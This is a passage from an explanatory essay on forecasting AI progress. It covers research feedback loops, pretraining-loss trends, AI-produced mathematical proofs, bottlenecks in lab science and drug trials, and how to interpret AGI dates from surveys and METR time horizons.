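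The main reply is that labs can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might help them do this better. Some improvements, such as more efficient code, may need little experimenting. There is too little evidence to be confident either way, but a lab could answer much of the question by randomly varying how much labour and compute each team gets. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an easier method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

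### Data and tasks that resist automation

Chan and colleagues cite research projecting that, after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, labs have got around these limits by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. Much of AI research suits this method, since an agent can change some training code and soon measure whether the result is better.

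This could produce a lopsided acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. AI could become superhuman at making AI more efficient while improving much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check.

Even within AI research, some tasks will be harder to automate than others, so Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in "growth spurts". Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Some improvements are also limited in how far they can go. For example, code that gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip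 can become at most twice as fast.

How much such tasks limit research depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose AI could do 90% of research tasks with unlimited compute, and all the human researchers moved to the other 10%. In Tadepalli's model, research could then go up to 366 times faster with a σ of 0.61, the value he uses, or up to 27 times faster with a σ of 0.3. In both cases the limit rises steeply as AI takes over more of the remaining tasks, so the speed of automation matters as much as how much has already happened.

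In the model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026), fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks. Part of the reason is that loops too weak on their own can reinforce each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.6% and hardware progress by 0.5%, and that a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.5%. Software alone would slow down, because its speed rises by less than its level. But when both improve by 1%, the speed of each rises by 1.1%, so both accelerate. Each turn of the hardware half of this loop would still take years.

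### Long training runs

In the accelerating example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, yet training a frontier model can take three months or more. A lab could shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. It is unclear how much time these methods could save.

Ord shows that the generation time determines what kind of explosion is possible. Gains come in steps, but an equation like Chan and colleagues' treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped with the next one. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period, so A can't become infinite in that period, however large each step is.

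A thought experiment by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff illustrates the difference. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. Now running twice as fast, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. If this pattern continues, the speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times faster after four years. From then on, they get 16 times faster every year, which is a very high but constant growth rate.

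Ord thinks something like this is plausible for AI. Progress would speed up while AI took over from people, continue at a fast but constant percentage rate once the generation time could shrink no further, and finally level off. Long training runs are therefore a strong argument against a literal singularity, but a weaker one against an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, which only requires years of progress to fit into months. Progress could also keep accelerating even if every training run took three months, as long as each new model was a bigger improvement than the last.

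### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The newest evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of the company's models since 2022, measured on OpenAI's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to solve major open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76.

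*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the earlier rate but takes less than eight months at the new one.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only "in a smaller part" to automation, even though it looks like what a feedback loop would produce. It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) explains the acceleration more specifically, saying that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it benefited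 from two years of research and a backlog of unused compute at the same time. If gw is right, the line is steep because OpenAI is catching up, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone.

The slow period before 2026 also exaggerates the contrast. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The gains came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI models with about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A sevenfold change in the loss trend therefore doesn't mean AI is improving seven times faster.

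Part of the bend may come from how OpenAI measured the loss, a possibility that Ord has raised and thezvi doubts. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the earlier progress. The recent fall could also matter more than its size suggests. No model can predict text perfectly, and OpenAI expects smaller falls to bring larger gains in ability as the loss nears its unknown minimum. Anthropic's chief science officer has since published the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), so outsiders can start to compare labs.

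OpenAI thinks pretraining research could produce an "avalanche" of advances as soon as 2027, as mathematics did in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because mathematicians can check a proof without running a large experiment. OpenAI acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments, but argues that researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years.

### One jump or a continuing acceleration

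A single jump in the pace of progress is much weaker evidence of a loop than a pace that keeps rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI ability around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It found no acceleration on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

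In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's doubled once, in late 2025. If Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, that could explain its acceleration without a feedback loop. This is a serious alternative to METR's conclusion that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. However, METR also saw some growth rates rise further in recent months, which a single jump wouldn't explain.

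Tadepalli disputes the 80% for another reason. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that when AI makes researchers faster, a lab has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Once he counts that compute, AI's share falls below 50%. In Greenblatt's formula for research speed, doubling labour alone makes research about 1.5 times faster, while doubling compute as well makes it twice as fast. The distinction matters because a software explosion would have to happen without the extra compute.

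### How near the threshold is

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in 2026 whether the loop already sustains itself. They multiply three numbers, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1:

- The return on research effort, which plays the same role as r. They set it at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
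- The gain in ability from better algorithms. A 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points.
- The gain in research productivity from more able AI. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point on the index has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

A 1% improvement in algorithms therefore makes research about 0.6% more productive (0.065 × 9). That leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then one of about 0.35%, and so on until the effect dies out. The loop would sustain itself only if each point on the index raised research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI hasn't reached that threshold but has been getting closer to it.

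Their input figures are too uncertain for the gap between 9% and 15% to be reassuring. One recent estimate they cite is that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, rather than three. If that figure is right and everything else is unchanged, the return on research effort would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The labs could reduce this uncertainty considerably by publishing how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI agents, and how much training compute their recent models used.

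## How far the speed-up would reach into mathematics, medicine and industry

If AI research went ten times faster, other fields would probably not keep pace. How much each field sped up would depend largely on how long it takes to test an idea. A computer can check a mathematical proof within hours, but a test on living cells usually takes days, and showing that a drug is safe and works takes years.

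### Mathematics

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against basic rules of logic. The kernel follows rigid rules, unlike a language model, which works statistically. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

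Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, after finding it with Claude in about six weeks. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that certain points where a particular function equals zero all lie on one line. It determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted it in under 28 minutes.

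A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the one in Mathlib, a necessary check because a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would also have compiled. Several checkers accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof.

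Few people expected a proof so soon. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested a month earlier that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Earlier in the year, an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but raised the share of the points known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, as Anthropic reported.

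OpenAI's largest release came on 6 October and included an internal model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to compute an answer even slightly better than the standard approximation. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that the proof came with a Lean certificate but that apparently nobody had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, called it "some alien craziness" and found that it relied on a completely new construction.

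On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about how hard certain sums are to compute. For a square of four numbers, with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants stay fairly easy to compute as the square gets larger, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for permanents grows faster than any fixed power of the square's width. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that both proofs come with Lean versions and that their techniques look similar. Anthropic's proof gives a slightly stronger bound. Two labs reaching the same result on the same day is some evidence that neither was just lucky.

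Finally, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December. The conjecture is that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. A match can be continuous without being smooth. For example, y = x³ matches a line to itself continuously, but the match isn't smooth because its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero. Disproving the conjecture required a space that matches the sphere continuously but has no smooth match with it. Lean confirmed that one such space exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the Lean check did not cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many.

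Mathematics can tolerate a high failure rate because results can be checked quickly and a failed attempt uses only compute. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, for the October release, OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced 372 groups of related results, using an average of three hours of compute per solution. If each group counts as one solved problem, more than 90% of the attempts failed.

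The check covers only what is in the code, though. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the accompanying paper, but Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) also reports that OpenAI gave a committee of five physicists a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, instead of publishing it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

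People also take much longer to understand a proof than a computer takes to check it. Moshkovitz said the Unique Games paper was impossible to read without help from AI, and Alpöge does not yet understand all of his own proof. One team cut his proof to about 76,000 lines (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*), which is still 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page. This matters to mathematicians because they value such problems partly for the new ideas that a solution brings, as Tao said in March (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

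Explaining and tidying AI's work may become a larger part of researchers' work. When Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the shortest network connecting a set of points, they said that GPT-6.2 Astra had produced the main ideas. Their own work was to verify the argument and make it simpler and clearer. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who instead rushed to publish a milestone result of their own before the rumoured AI proof appeared.

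More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, have warned in an open letter that the AI industry's rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. OpenAI has since helped set up an independent group of leading mathematicians to advise it.

The results don't show how well the same methods will work in other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, expects them to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Even if Yudkowsky is right, AI would learn very slowly where tests take a long time. A clinical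 trial can give a definite answer, for example, but an AI might have to wait eight years for it.

### Laboratory science

AI can supply a laboratory with ideas faster than the laboratory can test them, which makes testing the bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory had 10 good ideas a month and tested them all. With AI it has 15, but it can test only 11. Its output rises by only 10% despite 50% more ideas, and the backlog grows by four ideas a month. The extra ideas still have some value, because the laboratory can choose the best 11 of the 15, but how much depends on how well anyone can judge ideas before testing them.

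Automated laboratories address the bottleneck directly. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots ran the experiments. The goal was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40%. The problem suited automation very well because, unlike in a study of how mice age, each test was small, the robots could run thousands side by side, and the result was a number.

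Faster experiments still have to be interpreted correctly. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The robots had done the physical work, but the software that identified the products was unreliable. Biology can be harder still. Chan and colleagues expect AI there to depend more on real-world feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive.

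### A drug that still needs eight years of trials

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test in people. If AI cuts discovery to five months, patients get the drug after 8.4 years instead of 12. Discovery would be almost ten times faster, but the whole process would be only 1.4 times faster. By the formula for partial automation, even instant discovery would make the process only 1.5 times faster.

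The larger gain could come from testing more drugs at the same time. A team that needs five months per candidate can find nine candidates in the time it used to take to find one. The table is based on the assumptions that testing each candidate takes 2,000 patients, that each candidate has a 10% chance of success, and that one drug's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

| Candidates tested side by side | Patients needed | Chance that at least one works | Average number of working drugs |
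|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 19% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 65% | 1 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 99.5% | 5 |

Patients still wait at least 8.4 years for a drug, but they are much more likely to get one. The number of patients willing to join trials limits how many candidates can be tested. If only 5,000 people with a rare disease are willing, researchers can test just two candidates, no matter how many AI has designed. Money and hospital staff also limit testing. The table overstates the chance of getting a drug if the candidates resemble each other, since ten drugs aimed at the same wrong protein would probably all fail.

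Better drugs would ease the shortage of trial patients. As a rule, if a drug has twice the effect, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect it. The 20,000 patients who could test ten ordinary drugs could then test about 40 drugs with twice the effect. Large effects can also show up sooner, which would shorten some trials, but no statistical method can show within a month whether a treatment causes harm after five years.

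The evidence so far suggests that AI helps more with designing molecules than with choosing what they should do in the body. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase I trials, which mainly test safety, a higher rate than is usual for the industry. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, the success rate was about 40%, roughly the same as for other drugs, though this was based on only ten molecules.

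A later trial was more encouraging. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for a lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to design a drug against it, rentosertib. In results published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 ml more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 ml. The trial had 71 patients split between four groups, so it can't establish how well the drug works. That will take a larger and longer trial, and trials are the part of drug development that AI has done least to shorten.

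AI may get quicker results by finding new uses for existing drugs, because doctors already know something about their safety. *From AGI to ASI* mentions a 2026 system in which AI agents propose such uses and compete to find the best hypothesis. Researchers would still have to show that the drug works against the new disease.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He argues that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology. The same researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that talent matters a lot and that many more equally talented minds could make them at least ten times as often.

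Amodei doesn't expect intelligence to overcome every obstacle, and lists five things that limit it:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- The need for data. Cleverer physicists can't make up for the measurements that a larger particle accelerator would provide.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
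- Constraints from humans. Laws, trial rules and people's habits can all slow a technology down.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He thinks AI will find ways around some of these over time, for instance by inventing cell experiments that replace slower animal experiments. He says many clinical trials take so long because the drugs barely work. Covid-19 vaccines, which worked very well, reached the public in under a year.

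This answer is only partly convincing. For the 12-year process in the drug example to run ten times faster, discovery and trials together would have to take 1.2 years. That may be possible for a vaccine in a pandemic, when infections are frequent and governments pay for factories in advance. It would not be possible for a drug meant to prevent dementia 15 years later, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted the disease. Amodei's prediction is more plausible for laboratory discoveries than for treatments that patients can get.

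*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), from the Oxford research group Forethought, makes the broader claim that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse base this on the growth of research effort. The human part grows by about 4% a year, whereas they estimate that the amount of mental work AI can do has been growing roughly 25-fold a year. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort would rise far faster than it ever has.

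A rough calculation shows why this might be enough. If research effort keeps growing by 4% a year, the total over the next century will be about 1,240 times this year's effort. Fitting that into ten years would take an average of 124 times today's effort each year. If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, it would pass that level within two years of matching the effort of human researchers.

The calculation assumes that progress depends only on total effort, and leaves out duplicated work and time spent waiting for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments will hold some fields back, but expect AI to use experiments better and eventually to build more equipment for them. Their claim is strongest for fields that rely on calculation and simulation. In other fields, whether it holds depends on how fast laboratories and factories can grow.

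### Research or ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think both of these claims overstate the importance of research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), written for Epoch AI, they argue that AI's largest economic effects will come from automating ordinary jobs. They estimate that R&D spending may account for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. Much of the rest came from giving workers more and better equipment.

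Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI won't automate research long before it automates everything else. Medical researchers, for example, reason about biology, but they also handle equipment, coordinate with colleagues and keep long projects on track. An AI that could do the whole job could probably do most other jobs too, and the market for those is far larger. Soon afterwards, the two co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work, so they have a commercial interest in this view, as Amodei has in his.

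AI's effect on growth depends heavily on their estimate that R&D accounts for 20% of productivity growth. At that share, if productivity grows by 2% a year, R&D contributes 0.4 points. If AI made that contribution ten times as large, growth would rise to 5.6%. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but far short of the 30% a year that some forecasters mean by transformative AI. If R&D instead accounts for 60% of growth, or 1.2 points, the same tenfold increase would raise growth to 12.8%.

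One reply is that 20% is too low. Companies use each other's discoveries without paying for them, and these benefits are hard to trace to any R&D budget. New equipment is also often worth buying only because someone invented a better version, so part of equipment's measured contribution should be credited to research. Another reply is that Erdil and Barnett could be right about where most of the money will come from but wrong about what AI will transform first. AI research is a likely early case because it takes place mostly on computers, inside companies that are eager to automate it.

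*From AGI to ASI* estimates that the cost of the compute needed for a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. If that continues, a job that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The paper calls the result "Cognitive Industrialization" and says it would happen even if AI never became more capable than it is now. Ordinary work could then change without any new scientific discovery. For example, an insurance company could afford to use today's best AI on every claim.

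### Robots, factories and chip plants

Chan and colleagues take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, but they acknowledge that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory compliance all take time. A new battery design, for example, doesn't help drivers until a factory can make the battery.

Even an idea that needs no factory may not be useful immediately. OpenAI's October results include a method for multiplying matrices, the large tables of numbers used in most of an AI system's calculations. For tables 10,000 numbers wide, the method's estimated number of operations is about a third of that for the previous record method. But such estimates leave out fixed overhead, which can be enormous, and according to a summary reprinted by Mowshowitz, nobody has yet found a case in which the new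 method is faster in practice.

Robots could shorten the path from an idea to a product by working in laboratories, mines and construction as well as on assembly lines. Their effect would depend most on how fast they could build more of themselves. If a million robots and the factories that make them doubled every year, there would be about a billion robots after ten years, but reaching that number would take 30 years if each doubling took three. The slowest step in production would limit this growth. Even if AI designed a robot in an afternoon, the robot would have to wait for its motors if the motor factory had no spare capacity. *From AGI to ASI* makes no forecast about robotics, although its timetable for AI would have much larger effects if robots kept up.

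Chip plants are a special case because AI runs on the chips they make. Making many more chips requires new plants, which cost billions of dollars, take several years to build, and need machines that only a few companies can make. Software that learned to run existing machines better would help sooner than a plan for a new plant, but only until those machines reached full capacity.

The delay between designing something and making it can be dangerous as well as costly. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus copies itself and spreads, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to one person at a time.

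## How to read a date given for AGI

When two forecasts conflict, the first thing to check is whether they are for the same event. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed two forecasters who seemed far apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, expected superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, who thinks AI will matter more for ordinary work than for research, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, meaning he gives it even odds of arriving by then. Their dates were for different events, and Patel (2026) recounts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on much more than he had expected.

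### What to ask about a date

A definition of AGI should make clear whether a date refers to when the AI exists or when people use it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He also gives even odds that ten years or more will then pass before AI does half of those jobs. A headline could accurately give his date as either 2034 or the mid-2040s, depending on the definition.

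A year also means little without a probability. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the chances add up to 50%.

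Forecasts go out of date quickly. Demis Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, in May 2026 that it might arrive around 2030, and a few months later that it could take two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Together these forecasts cover almost every year from 2028 to 2035, so a reader needs to know the month in which he made the one being quoted.

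The method behind a date matters because different methods go wrong in different ways. Survey results can depend on how the question is worded, a trend can change, and a model can have a bad input. When somebody gives a date without a method, the main evidence for it is the speaker's record and access to information.

Finally, a speaker may have an interest in the date they give. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. A lab that raises money on the promise of AGI has a commercial reason to say it is close, and a well-known sceptic has a reputation to protect. Such motives are reasons to look for independent evidence, though they don't make a forecast wrong.

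### Surveys and expert panels

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its best-known question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts told participants to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as when serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The group also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable.

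*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Their forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. This is odd because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first.

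AI Impacts asked when occupations could be automated, not when employers would automate them, so the later date does not also require the economy to adopt the technology, although Sarma and colleagues say it does. The wording probably matters more. People who read "tasks" may think of things that computers already do, while those who read "every occupation" may think of the job that seems hardest to automate. In the 2022 round, participants received random subsets of the questions, so a person might never have had to reconcile the two answers. Sarma and colleagues report that different wordings can shift dates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

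AI Impacts held its newest survey round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date for every task had moved to 2042 and the date for every occupation to 2098. The reason for such a large gap is unclear, according to the survey. The date for every task had been 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022, so most of the change came in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

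AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023 to the newest round of its survey. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Frontier labs publish less at those venues than they used to, so the people who see the strongest models are probably underrepresented. The answers are also two years old and predate almost all the mathematical results AI produced in 2026.

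The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a more recent source, surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its members also give their answers more thought than respondents to a typical poll do. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

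*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's April and May 2026 forecasts for a strict version of AGI. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To qualify, a system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

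These dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, and the median date given that condition is 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The experts' conditional chance rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%.

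The panel's definition is easier to meet than AI Impacts' in several ways, since it leaves out physical work and lets AI cost more than people. Yet the panel's date is later, even though its members had seen more than a year of further progress. Requiring most of the panel to agree might add a few years. The rest of the difference must come from who answered and how they understood the question. Surveys are therefore good evidence that researchers expect AGI sooner than they used to, but weak evidence for any particular year.

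### METR's time horizon

Trend forecasts start from something that researchers can measure. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score.
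2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
3. It runs the AI agent on each task six times and checks for cheating.
4. It fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

For example, if an agent succeeds at 70% of two-hour tasks and 30% of 12-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% at about five hours. The agent may need far less than five hours to do such a task. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance at a particular task may be higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

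METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The table extends this to 167 hours, which is a month's work at 2,000 hours a year. That takes 3.8 doublings (12 × 2^3.8 ≈ 167).

| Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Date reached | Horizon this implies for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 months | January 2027 | 121 hours |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 | 68 hours |
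| 7 months | 27 months | Spring 2028 | 32 hours |

METR originally estimated the doubling time at seven months. Its fit to models released since 2023 gives about 129 days, a little over four months, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). Three months is slightly shorter than the low end of that interval. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the recent pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because labs can't keep raising reinforcement learning's share of their compute once that share is large.

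The starting point is at least as uncertain as the doubling time. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would reach a month in October 2027 if it started at 5 hours, or in July 2026 if it started at 66. One METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20.

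METR has too few long tasks to do much better. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and that METR timed people on just five of those. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would give up a month to do it.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026 would change the dates in the table here by about a month at most. By October, according to Metavert, METR's own table had no figures for newer frontier models. The last column here is therefore an extrapolation, and nobody has shown which of its three figures is closest.

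A month-long horizon would not necessarily mean AGI. The agent would still fail about half of the month-long tasks, and its horizon in other kinds of work could be far shorter. METR's tasks also have clear goals and don't depend on knowing a company's history, so METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor, not an experienced employee. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Metavert also reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the automatic scoring had passed.

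Data from real workplaces suggest the same. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks agents complete inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than the trend predicts, and that the gap is growing. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest. This is a serious objection to using the chart to forecast what AI will do at work. It is weaker evidence about what AI could do, because staff decide which tasks to hand over and may keep the long ones.

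### The AI Futures Project and Metaculus

The AI Futures Project used to base its forecasts on time horizons but now gives them less weight because, it says, nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a lab's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It prefers to measure "coding uplift", or how many times faster AI makes software engineers.

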